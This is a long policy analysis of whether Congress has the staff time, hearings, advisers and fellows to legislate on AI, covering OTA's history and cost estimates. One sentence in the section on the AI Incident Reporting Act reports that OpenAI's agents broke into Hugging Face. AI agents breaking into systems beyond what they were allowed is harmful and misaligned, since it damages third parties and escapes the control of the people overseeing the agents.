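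In 2023, 54 percent of senior aides with an opinion were satisfied with staff knowledge and skills. The comparable figure for 2016, excluding neutral and "don't know" answers, is about 62 percent. Different people answered in each year, so the figures do not prove a decline, but they give no support to the idea that the problem has eased. Among the 2023 aides with an opinion, 81 percent reported feeling overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs, and 84 percent were frustrated at not being able to achieve as much as they would like.

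Aides in the same survey blamed polarization as well as workload. Eighty percent of Democratic aides strongly agreed that otherwise uncontroversial ideas had failed in recent years because of it, and 88 percent of Republican aides agreed at least to some degree. Goldschmidt did not ask them whether polarization or lack of time mattered more.

### A time budget for one AI draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Whether a legislative assistant in another office had time to read it depends on how much of the year other duties take.

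The U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019) put average leave for staff in members' offices at 25.6 days a year. After leave and federal holidays, about 45 working weeks remain. The next table uses an assumed 30 weeks with the House in session and the foundation's figures for weekly hours. The hours for mail, meetings and preparation are also assumptions, because none of these surveys measured them.

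| An aide's year | Hours |
|---|---|
| 30 weeks in session, at 53 hours | 1,590 |
| 15 weeks out of session, at 43 hours | 645 |
| Mail, at 8 hours a week | −360 |
| Meetings with visitors and colleagues, at 12 hours a week | −540 |
| Preparing for hearings and votes, at 15 hours a session week | −450 |
| Left for work on policy | 885 |

If the aide covers five policy areas and gives them equal time, each gets 177 hours a year, or just under four a week. Those hours have to cover all the office's work on the subject except answering letters, receiving visitors and preparing for hearings and votes.

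A page of a bill in this format holds roughly 150 words, so an aide could skim the AI draft at a minute a page in four and a half hours. A close reading, at five minutes a page, takes about 22 hours because much of the text amends other laws. Early on, the draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), renumbers eight paragraphs of a 2020 statute and inserts new definitions ahead of them, so the aide has to read the statute alongside the bill. Together, the two readings take 27 hours, nearly seven weeks of the time available for this policy area. Other sections deal with schools, labor statistics and cybersecurity, so the aide may also need colleagues with their own full portfolios to read parts of the draft.

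The aide also has to keep up with other AI bills. Suppose there are 100 in the session and each takes half an hour to skim and summarize. That adds 50 hours and brings the total to 77, or 44 percent of the year's allowance. If AI shares that allowance with privacy, broadband and semiconductors and gets half the hours, reading bills alone takes up 87 percent of AI's share. A chatbot might shorten the skimming, but the office would still need someone who understood the bill well enough to advise the member.

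The result depends heavily on how many policy areas an aide covers. An aide with three areas would have 295 hours for each, and this reading would take about a quarter of them. With eight areas, the aide would have 111 hours for each, and the reading would take 70 percent. Five more hours of meetings each week would cut the time an aide with five areas has for each from 177 hours to 132. The number of weeks in session matters much less. Five more session weeks would lengthen the aide's year by 50 hours but add 75 hours of preparation, a net loss of only 25 hours across all areas.

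Under these assumptions, an aide can read the main AI bill of the year and skim the rest, but doing so in time for a committee's deadline is harder. If the text for a markup appears only 24 hours ahead, the aide has one working day, or 10 to 11 hours in a session week. That is long enough to skim 269 pages and write a few questions, but less than half the time a close reading takes. One manager in a House support office told Goldschmidt in 2022 that Congress moved too fast to deliberate and that the growing size of bills made it impossible to refine their text. This is one person's opinion, but these estimates support it for any bill of this length that arrives at short notice.

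Furnas and LaPira put the average aide's time in Congress at 3.1 years. At four hours a week, an aide with five areas would spend about 550 hours on one of them over that period, the equivalent of three months of full-time work. An aide who worked only on AI, like the fellow Representative Moran plans to recruit, would have five times as many hours for the subject each year, even with the same load of mail, meetings and preparation.

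### Attempts to free time

House leaders have tried to change the calendar, with mixed results. In 2011 the new Republican majority scheduled more weeks in the district and made the times of the first and last votes of the week more consistent. The leaders wanted members to have a predictable schedule and more time with constituents, and hoped the remaining days in Washington would be more focused. The foundation's survey of members that year included questions about the effects, which between 13 and 15 members answered.

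Most of them liked the predictability. Eighty percent agreed that their Washington schedule had become more predictable, and 62 percent spent more time with their families. About a third attended more committee hearings and meetings. But only 13 percent spent more time studying policy, and another 13 percent spent less. Fifty-three percent found their time in Washington more productive, and 33 percent disagreed.

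How members divide their time helps explain why. In a district week, a member spends about 8 or 9 of 59 working hours on policy, compared with 20 to 30 hours in a session week. More district weeks therefore leave members less time for policy, unless they use their shorter stays in Washington much more efficiently. In the time budget above, aides have more time for policy work in a week without votes (23 hours) than in a session week (18 hours). They can catch up on a technical bill during a recess, but the member they need to brief is usually away.

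The House took up the problem again in 2019, when it set up the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. The committee made 202 recommendations before it closed in 2022. Its scheduling ideas included set times for committee meetings and a shared calendar to show committees where their meetings clashed. The calendar could have flagged double bookings like those in the 2012 schedule, but a member who sits on several committees and spends only part of the week in Washington will still have clashes.

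There is little evidence that the committee's work gave members more time to think. Goldschmidt credits it with some of the gains that aides reported in 2023, but the three largest were in expertise, human resources and technology. When Goldschmidt asked aides in 2022 which of the committee's reforms were very important, their top four answers were reclaiming Congress's constitutional duties, improving staff pay and recruitment, fixing the budget process and keeping Congress running in an emergency, not changing the schedule. The Tuesday evening votes of November 2026 suggest that the House still plans its weeks around members' flights.

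Other proposals would cut tasks instead of moving them. Furnas and LaPira want the House to centralize basic computer support and routine office functions, which each member's office now handles separately. That would free money and some staff hours, though mostly those of administrative staff. They also suggest that members spend less time on fundraising calls. By members' own estimates, campaign work takes about 14 hours of a session week, compared with 21 to 29 for policy, so halving it would free about seven hours. Members have reason to resist, since according to Goldschmidt and Lorelei Kelly in Good Authority, both parties give the best committee seats to the members who raise the most money.

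## Where do legislators get their technical information?

An aide with about four hours a week for a subject cannot research it from scratch, and the member has even less time. Both rely on people who have already sorted the information and decided what to leave out: witnesses at hearings, expert colleagues, party leaders, lobbyists, and the nonpartisan analysts at CRS and GAO.

### Attention as a bottleneck

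The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of why busy people decide this way. He argued that nobody has the information or time to list every option, work out the consequences of each and choose the best, as the textbook model of rational choice assumes, so people consider a few options and take the first that seems good enough. He called this bounded rationality. On this account, a member who supports an AI testing bill because a trusted colleague wrote it is behaving sensibly, since checking every definition would take hours away from other bills.

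In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that limited attention shapes how governments respond to information. Congress can work on many subjects at once by assigning them to different committees, but a law also needs floor time and the attention of party leaders, who can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Information on most subjects therefore accumulates with little effect until a crisis or a campaign draws leaders' attention to one of them, and then Congress moves quickly. Jones and Baumgartner expect long periods of little change and occasional bursts, because the response depends on when leaders notice a problem as well as on how serious it is.

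The coronavirus set off a burst of congressional attention. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, reports that two hearings mentioned "coronavirus" in 2019, five in January 2020, 39 in February and more than 50 in the first two weeks of March. In that case, attention roughly followed the threat. But most members started paying attention to AI in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, although researchers had been working on the technology for decades.

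If Jones and Baumgartner are right, more committee staff would let Congress study more subjects at once but would do little to increase the number that reach a vote. The added staff could still make members better informed when Congress takes up a subject.

### What committees learn from hearings

Hearings leave a public record, so researchers can measure what committees ask and whom they ask. In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) used published summaries to classify 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all committee hearings in that period, by purpose and stance. A hearing's purpose could be to examine a problem, how an agency was carrying out an existing policy, or a proposed solution such as a bill. Its stance was "positional" if the committee heard only one side and "exploratory" if it heard several sides or neutral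 analysis. One dissenting witness was enough to make a hearing exploratory, so even hearings with lopsided testimony could count as exploratory.

| Hearings, 1971–2010 | All subjects | Science and technology | Trend in science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of witnesses | 11 | 8 | No significant change |
| Share about a proposed solution | 44% | 31% | Down about 4 points per Congress |
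| Share that were exploratory | 69% | 71% | Up about 2 points per Congress |

Technology hearings became more balanced over time, but fewer of them examined a bill or regulation. Hearings on other subjects did worse on balance and number of witnesses. Among the 19 subjects with enough hearings to analyze, the average number of witnesses fell in 16, five became more one-sided, and attention to solutions fell in 12. Science and technology had the largest drop in attention to solutions.

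The size of that drop is doubtful. Only 309 of the hearings dealt with science and technology, about 15 in each two-year Congress, so a few hearings could change the percentage a lot. A steady fall of four points per Congress would also add up to 76 points over the period, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 31 percent. The decline itself is more believable, and it matters for drafting because a committee can hold a good hearing on the dangers of AI without learning whether a particular definition of "frontier developer" would work.

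Lewallen and colleagues argue that when committees spend less time on proposals, members turn to party leaders to find out what a bill would do, and votes become more partisan. They cite earlier research that found six subjects, including science and technology, on which votes had become more prone to party division. All six also had fewer hearings focused on solutions. A random draw of six from the 19 subjects would produce this result only about 3 percent of the time, so the overlap is probably not chance. It does not show whether the decline in these hearings caused the partisanship or the reverse, and the researchers think each contributes to the other. They also accept that committees may have held fewer hearings on solutions because they needed other information, such as how agencies were performing.

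The main example is a Senate bill against human trafficking. At the Judiciary Committee's hearing, four senators and four advocates supported the bill, and none of them discussed it in much detail. The bill limited spending on abortion services, but Democrats noticed this only in March 2015, two months after the bill was introduced, when it was about to reach the floor. The Senate passed it 99–0, but only after a series of largely partisan procedural votes. A better hearing would have raised the dispute earlier and saved floor time, though it would not have settled the parties' disagreement about abortion.

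### Who testifies, and why

The committee chair has the final say over most hearing witnesses, although the minority can call its own on at least one day. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. Of the witnesses whose affiliation was known, 25 percent were federal officials, 11 percent came from state and local governments, 9 percent from corporations, 8 percent from think tanks and universities, and 6 percent from trade associations. The number of witnesses has fallen since the late 1970s to about a fifth of its peak, though the records for the latest years are incomplete.

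A study of House hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2016 counted words that tend to go with analytical statements, to compare which witnesses offer analysis and which offer stories or opinions. Federal officials and researchers used the highest share of these words, while unaffiliated citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words. That difference is small, and word counts don't measure whether the analysis is sound, but it suggests that the choice of witnesses affects the kind of information a committee gets.

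Ban and colleagues also found that House committees invited more federal officials, researchers and corporations to hearings without a bill. Once committees had a bill, they invited more witnesses in total and more unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose testimony shows the chair who will support or oppose it. If the Model Testing Act followed this pattern, professors and engineers would testify before the bill had any wording for them to criticize, and interest groups would testify after it was drafted.

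Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two. The drop in officials was concentrated in subjects the president had emphasized in State of the Union speeches. Chairs seem to give up some expertise to keep the other party's administration from making its case. When Democrats take over the House in January 2027 under President Trump, committees may hear slightly less from the agencies that would carry out an AI law.

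Internal expertise seems to help committees find outside experts. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment with other committees. They found that the two invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses after Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. House committees also lost many of their own staff that year, so the office's closure may not explain the whole drop.

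In Ban and colleagues' data, witnesses offered more analysis when more members attended and spoke, and less in more polarized committees. Crowded schedules may therefore reduce the quality of hearings as well as attendance.

### Cues from colleagues

Members vote on many bills that never came before their own committees. They can follow a colleague who knows the subject when voting on these bills, which political scientists call cue-taking. Cue-taking is hard to measure because colleagues who trust each other usually have similar views and similar voters, and would often vote the same way without any cue.

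Christian Fong, who also worked on the study of oversight training, got around this problem by studying members who joined committees partway through a Congress. Most committee seats are filled at the start, but some open later because a member dies, resigns or moves, and the replacement starts learning a new subject at a time that has little to do with elections. *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* covers 289 such assignments in the House and Senate from 1979 to 2015. Fong counted a colleague as close to the new committee member if the colleague had cosponsored at least ten of the member's bills in the previous three Congresses, or five if they belonged to different parties. Fong then matched each pair with a similar pair in which neither legislator sat on the committee, and compared how much each pair's agreement changed on that committee's bills.

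Close colleagues voted together 73.5 percent of the time before the assignment. The new expertise raised their agreement by 2.9 percentage points, or about four votes in a Congress. The increase was 4.5 points between members of different parties and 1.4 points within a party, though the latter was not statistically significant. Fong explains that a colleague in the same party usually votes with the party, so the cue adds little, whereas an expert in the other party can supply information that party leaders do not.

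From this, Fong estimated that cues decide 18.4 percent of all votes, with a range of 5.4 to 31.5 percent. This estimate is less certain than the 2.9-point result because it multiplies the four votes by about 46 sources of cues per legislator and assumes that these cues add up. If several trusted colleagues influence the same vote, the true share is lower. It could also be higher, because veteran committee members probably know more than the newcomers in the study and have more influence.

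Cue-taking, in which legislators follow better-informed colleagues, lets a few experts inform a whole chamber, which makes the shortage of technical staff less serious than the number of specialists suggests. But those colleagues also learned the subject from someone, so any bias in a committee's hearings or its contact with lobbyists can spread to members who took part in neither.

### Summaries from party leaders

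James Curry concluded in *Legislating in the Dark* (2015) that House party leaders and committee chairs use other members' dependence on them for information to win votes and keep their party together. He drew on interviews with members and aides, his own observation of Congress, and data on important bills. Leaders have larger staffs and help negotiate the major bills, so they know what is in them. They can also withhold the text until shortly before the vote, change it late, or write it in language that few members can follow. Rank-and-file members then have to trust the leaders' summary or vote without one.

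The 2017 tax law shows how little time legislators can have to study a bill. Republican majorities moved it through both chambers in five weeks, and the bill that became law never had a hearing, according to Lewallen and colleagues. The text on the Senate floor had handwritten changes in the margins. In 2025, at least one House member admitted voting for a budget bill without knowing it would restrict state AI laws.

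Leaders have reasons for speed besides control. A negotiated text can fall apart if every interest group has a month to attack it, and members accept a summary partly because it saves them time. Still, in Curry's account, members are short of time partly because of their workload and partly because leaders choose when to release a bill. An additional aide would help a member read a bill released a week before a vote, but would help much less with one released the night before.

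### Lobbyists as unpaid staff

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff modeled lobbying as a matching grant of information, political intelligence and labor that helps legislators do more of what they already want to do. Their model offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend so much time with members who already agree with them. The common assumption that lobbyists win votes with campaign money or by persuading undecided members does not explain this.

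Suppose an aide has eight hours a week to split between AI and privacy. The member cares equally about both, so each gets four hours. An AI company then offers an hour of its expert's time for every hour the aide spends on AI. The aide's four hours now produce eight hours' worth of work on AI, but still only four on privacy. The office makes faster progress on AI legislation, even though the member's opinions haven't changed and no one has bought a vote. Because each hour on AI now achieves more, the member may also move some of the privacy hours to AI.

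The model predicts that lobbyists will help allies, since an opponent would not use the help. It also implies that well-funded groups can decide which subjects move forward, even if everything they tell an office is true. A lobbyist who misleads an ally risks losing access, so lying may be a smaller problem than the other side having no one to draft for it. Offices with few policy staff gain the most from a free expert but are least able to check the expert's work.

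Technology companies have many lobbyists who can give legislators technical information. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, puts the ratio at about one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, but with 535 members it is closer to one for every 1.65. The same six companies had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter (Issue One, 2026).

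The six companies have about twice as many lobbyists as the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee have staff combined. But not all of the lobbyists work full time for these companies, and some of their work is with the White House and federal agencies or on taxes, trade and antitrust. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many hours of AI expertise they give to congressional offices.

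Lobbying spending has grown with the number of bills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all the money is on the side of "no regulation, no accountability." But POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight. In Hall and Deardorff's model, such a company would help the sponsor of the Model Testing Act, while its rivals would help the sponsor of a weaker bill.

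Contact with interest groups may also affect what aides believe about voters. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a 2016 survey that asked senior congressional aides to estimate their constituents' opinions on several policies, including a higher federal minimum wage and the repeal of the Affordable Care Act. The aides' answers were systematically wrong when compared with estimates from public opinion surveys. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were further off, and aides' own opinions also influenced their estimates.

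This is a correlation, and aides who already agree with business groups may consult them most. However, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also ran two survey experiments to look for the sources of the errors. None of the issues concerned AI. But if aides misjudge opinion on the minimum wage, which voters have argued about for decades, they probably do no better on AI testing, which they may hear about from companies every week and from constituents only occasionally.

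### What senators heard about AI

The best-known AI hearings were six that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed all 15 hours of testimony from their 21 witnesses, who included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten industry representatives out of 16. But the paper's own witness list has eight of the 21 in the technology industry alone, three in both industry and research, and two who had left technology companies. Industry witnesses were therefore a majority only if the three who were also in research are included.

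Even eight corporate witnesses out of 21 is 38 percent, about four times the corporate share in all hearings from 1960 to 2018. None of the 21 worked for a federal agency, although federal officials are normally the largest group. Some imbalance was likely, because committees invite more companies when they have no bill yet, and in 2023 few people outside AI companies had worked on the most capable models.

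Leach grouped the testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead in order to protect American values. Senators left out some of the witnesses' caution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." He also dismissed a pause in AI development because he did not think it would happen.

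The examples show that senators and witnesses shared these ideas, but not that senators got them from the witnesses, since some senators may have held the same views before the first hearing. Leach also did not count how often senators challenged a claim.

The hearings also led toward regulation. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that would have required developers of advanced models to get a license from an independent body. Altman had proposed licensing at the first hearing. Ban and colleagues recount that Blumenthal told witnesses he could tie the framework's proposals to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others." Industry testimony shaped a strict proposal in this case, though a license can also protect companies already large enough to meet its terms.

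### The Insight Forums and the House task force

In the fall of 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young invited about 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates to nine AI Insight Forums. More than 60 senators came to the first, where the guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Usually only some of a committee's members attend a hearing, so the forum let far more senators hear from the same experts at once.

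The forums were closed to the press and the public. Schumer argued that this would encourage frank discussion instead of speeches for the cameras. Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that senators were letting the richest people in the industry advise them in private. Senators at the first forum had to submit their questions to the guests in writing.

Testimony tends to be less analytical in polarized committees, so removing the cameras could plausibly improve it. But a private session leaves no transcript for absent aides to consult or outside engineers to check for mistakes. It also prevents the kind of check that Leach's list of witnesses allows. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on nondefense AI research and left most of the lawmaking to the committees. The forums may have taught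 senators a lot, but they gave the committees no more time to write bills.

The House set up a task force on AI in February 2024 with 12 members from each party. Two California representatives led it: the chair, Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and the co-chair, Ted Lieu, studied computer science. Its members consulted more than 100 experts, and in December 2024 they published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. They advised Congress to proceed step by step and to rely on the agencies that already regulate each industry. The task force could not mark up bills, and it ended with that Congress.

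This kind of task force fits the evidence on cue-taking because it gives each party a dozen members whom colleagues can ask about AI. Obernolte later released the 269-page draft of June 2026 with Lori Trahan. However, this expertise is easy to lose because it belongs to individual members and their aides, who may retire, lose an election or take another job.

### Legislators who do not use AI

Members could also learn about AI by using it, but in September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Axios that they had never or rarely done so (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said she needed a "primer on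 AI."

These interviews were not a survey, so they do not show what share of Congress avoids the technology. Age explains only part of this avoidance. John Hickenlooper, a 74-year-old senator, told the reporters he uses AI for everything, and Bobby Scott, 79, the senior Democrat on the House education committee, uses it every day. Don Beyer, a 76-year-old representative, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

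Critics in the article argue that legislators cannot grasp how fast AI is changing if they never use it. Pallone replied in a statement that "you don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." Senator Tim Kaine, whose only exposure to AI has been email summaries that were often wrong, said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment more.

Pallone is right that legislators can write good laws about technology they don't personally use. Members of Congress regulate aircraft and medicines they could not build or test, but they rely on agencies that have employed specialists for decades and on long records of crashes and side effects. Congress has less expert help and fewer such records for AI, and much of what it hears comes from the companies it would regulate.

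Using AI themselves would give members a rough check on the claims of those companies and their critics. A senator whose only contact with AI is a bad email summary may underrate what current systems can do. A few hours with a chatbot would correct that impression but would not teach the senator how developers test models for dangerous abilities.

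## What technical advisers does Congress have, and could it have more?

A senator with a question about how developers test AI models for dangerous abilities can ask an analyst at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a committee aide, or a fellow temporarily assigned from a university or company. Before 1995, the senator's committee could also have asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that studied technology only for Congress. Many proposals for more technical help start with reviving OTA, but even its supporters disagree about how well it worked.

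### How OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, and the office opened in 1974. Members had been arguing over costly projects such as a supersonic airliner, and most of the government's scientists worked for the president, who was promoting those projects. In 1995, its last year, OTA had 143 permanent positions and a budget of about $22 million (about $47 million in 2026 dollars), roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies.

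An assessment normally began with a request from a committee chair, because the law didn't let individual members request one. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, decided which requests to accept. OTA's staff then planned the study, hired contractors to write background papers and recruited an advisory panel. Outside reviewers read the draft, and the board voted on whether to release it. The process usually took 18 months to two years. OTA published about 750 studies, including shorter papers.

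For a bill like the Model Testing Act, the Office of Technology Assessment would have put AI developers, security researchers and their critics on one panel. Its report would have explained what the tests can detect and who can run them, then set out options such as voluntary testing, mandatory testing or licensing, without recommending one. A committee chair who requested the report in March of a Congress's first year would have received it between September of the second year and the following March, after the next Congress had begun.

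Members did not trust OTA at first. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and appropriators had cut the budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). A *New York Times* columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of seizing control of the agency, and board members had placed their own aides on its staff. The board then stopped hiring staff and choosing advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defense, and OTA refused.

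### Why it closed

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own costs before anyone else's. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames House Speaker Newt Gingrich for the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and describes it as part of the Contract with America, the party's campaign platform. The Contract promised to cut committee staff by a third but did not mention OTA. In June 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller OTA with money from the Library of Congress, but the final spending bill gave the office only enough to shut down, which it did that September.

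The savings were too small to explain the decision. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, describes the closure as a largely symbolic cost saving. Critics also had three complaints about OTA's work.

The complaint about speed was fair, because committees often had to write a bill before an assessment was ready. But OTA's analysts also briefed aides and testified while a study was under way.

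The complaint that OTA duplicated other agencies' work had less merit in 1995 than it would now. CRS summarized research that others had done, and GAO mostly audited federal programs. Neither regularly ran long studies with outside panels. GAO now does, so a revived OTA would overlap with it far more than the old one did.

Conservatives also thought OTA leaned left. Their best-known example was the missile defense paper, which cast doubt on one of President Reagan's favorite programs. Those doubts did not in themselves show bias, and half the board's members were Republicans. In a 1988 headline, the Associated Press called OTA a "nonpartisan player." Still, OTA's staff chose the experts and framed the options, and an evenly split board could not remove every slant from those choices.

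OTA's defenders describe its record differently. Max Moran, who writes for the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government, calls it "a resounding success." The Federation of American Scientists, which also wants it back, argues that OTA closed because too few members used it. The federation applies a finding by science policy scholars that advice affects decisions only when people see it as credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to a choice they face. By the federation's account, people saw OTA's advice as credible and legitimate but never as salient.

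The rules on who could request OTA studies probably contributed to its closure. Because OTA worked for committee chairs, it had at most a few dozen regular clients, and other members had little reason to defend it. The House vote in June 1995 suggests that OTA had more support than the federation acknowledges, though members could vote to keep the office without having read any of its reports.

Defenders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) argue most strongly that Congress needs its own experts. Without them, the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) warns, Congress has to rely on whoever is selling the technology. Consistent with this, Ban and colleagues found that the two committees closest to OTA invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses after it closed in 1995. Those committees also lost staff that year, which may explain some of the drop.

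### Who advises Congress on technology now

GAO has taken over much of OTA's work. It tried out technology assessments in 2002, and in January 2019 it brought its specialists together in a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It planned that year to expand the team from about 70 people to 140, almost exactly OTA's size when it closed. The team writes two-page explainers on new technologies as well as full assessments, including two on generative AI in 2024 and 2025. GAO as a whole had a budget of about $812 million and more than 3,000 staff in fiscal 2024.

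Unlike OTA, the team also audits federal science programs, so it spends only some of its time studying technology. Like OTA, it has trouble meeting demand. GAO gives priority to studies required by law and to requests from committee and party leaders, so a House member outside the relevant committees can read its reports but has little chance of getting one written.

CRS, by contrast, takes questions from every office and can often answer within days. In fiscal 2024 it had about 600 staff and a budget of about $136 million to cover every subject Congress handles. Its analysts can explain how competing AI bills define a frontier model and what other countries' laws require. But they work mostly from published research and don't test models, so they have little to summarize when the only evidence on a question is inside the companies.

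Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, whether Congress needed a new technology agency. In 2019 the academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS instead. It also proposed a small office under a science adviser to coordinate their work and help committees recruit specialists. The plan would have avoided creating a third agency with its own director and support staff, but it would have largely kept the existing rules on who can make requests.

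Some survey evidence suggests that Congress is shorter of staff knowledge and members' time than of advisers. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023), a study from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites the Congressional Management Foundation's 2016 survey of senior aides. In that survey, 81 percent of aides said access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise was very important, and 24 percent were very satisfied with it. That 57-point gap is large, but the gaps for staff knowledge and members' time were larger. Satisfaction with nonpartisan expertise also rose sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although Congress had not revived OTA.

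Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center argued in 2019 that congressional offices lack absorptive capacity, the ability to find technical advice, understand it and apply it to a decision. An aide with four hours a week for a subject may never open a 100-page GAO assessment, however good it is. On this view, a new advisory agency would help little unless offices also had staff with the time and background to use its work.

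Some committees have technical advisers. But when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, some Republican aides who spent 2025 and 2026 learning about AI will lose their jobs, just as Congress starts work on new AI bills.

### Fellows, and who pays them

Fellowship programs supply much of the technical talent in personal offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. TechCongress has placed engineers and other technologists since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service more recently began placing specialists in AI and biosecurity. Fellows work at no cost to the office, but most stay for about a year, so the office usually loses their expertise before the two-year Congress ends.

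Foundations and companies pay for technology fellows in Congress, which has caused a dispute. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics said the fellows would steer Congress toward focusing on distant catastrophes and toward rules, such as licensing, that favor the leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it does not direct its fellows' work. That December, Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed a group of AI fellows with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

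Other programs also depend on donors. TechCongress' *CDS Pilot Report* covers a trial that put digital specialists to work on Congress's own technology, and its acknowledgments include the Ford Foundation and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

The critics did not show that a donor had dictated a bill, and members choose their own fellows and can ignore them. But Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying suggests that a donor can influence legislation without dictating it, because free labor on a subject makes it easier for an office to work on that subject. A foundation that pays for ten AI fellows and none on farm policy gets more AI legislation, even if every fellow gives honest advice. Without fellows, though, some offices would have no one who understands the technology and would rely more on lobbyists for information.

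Congress could end the dispute by paying for the fellows itself. At the $80,110 that a House legislative assistant typically earned in 2025, 50 fellows would cost about $4 million a year before benefits.

Representative Moran's AI fellow will test the arrangement. Irwin found in October 2026 that no House member appeared to employ an aide working only on AI, and reported that other offices are likely to copy Moran. Moran wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so the fellow may not be an engineer. If an outside sponsor pays the salary, the sponsor's identity will be an issue in every AI meeting the fellow attends.

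Moran's office produced a timely bill without an AI specialist. At the end of June 2026, Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Irwin, no other bill would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack. A member who cares about a subject can apparently get a good idea into a bill with a generalist staff. An AI specialist would probably help more later, when the office negotiates definitions, answers companies' objections and judges other members' bills.

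### What the proposals would cost

The proposals for more expertise differ widely in price. The figures for an AI committee and for House aides are rough estimates.

| Proposal | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Congressional Capacity and Technology Office | $1 million for six staff |
| Revived OTA, at its sponsors' latest request | $6 million |
| AI committee with the average House committee's budget | About $9 million |
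| One AI aide for every House member, at a legislative assistant's median pay | About $35 million, before benefits |
| Revived OTA, at its 1995 size | About $47 million |

Even the most expensive of these costs far less than the $812 million that GAO received in 2024. It is harder to know whether members would use what they paid for.

### Reviving OTA

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 law that created it. The office's legal authority still exists, according to a release from Sen. Ben Ray Luján, one of the revival's Senate sponsors (*Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*). For this reason, Kinzler (2026), in *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*, argues that the new Congress can bring the office back without legislation. It would still need money from the annual legislative branch spending bill, but appropriators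 could provide that without waiting for a separate bill to pass.

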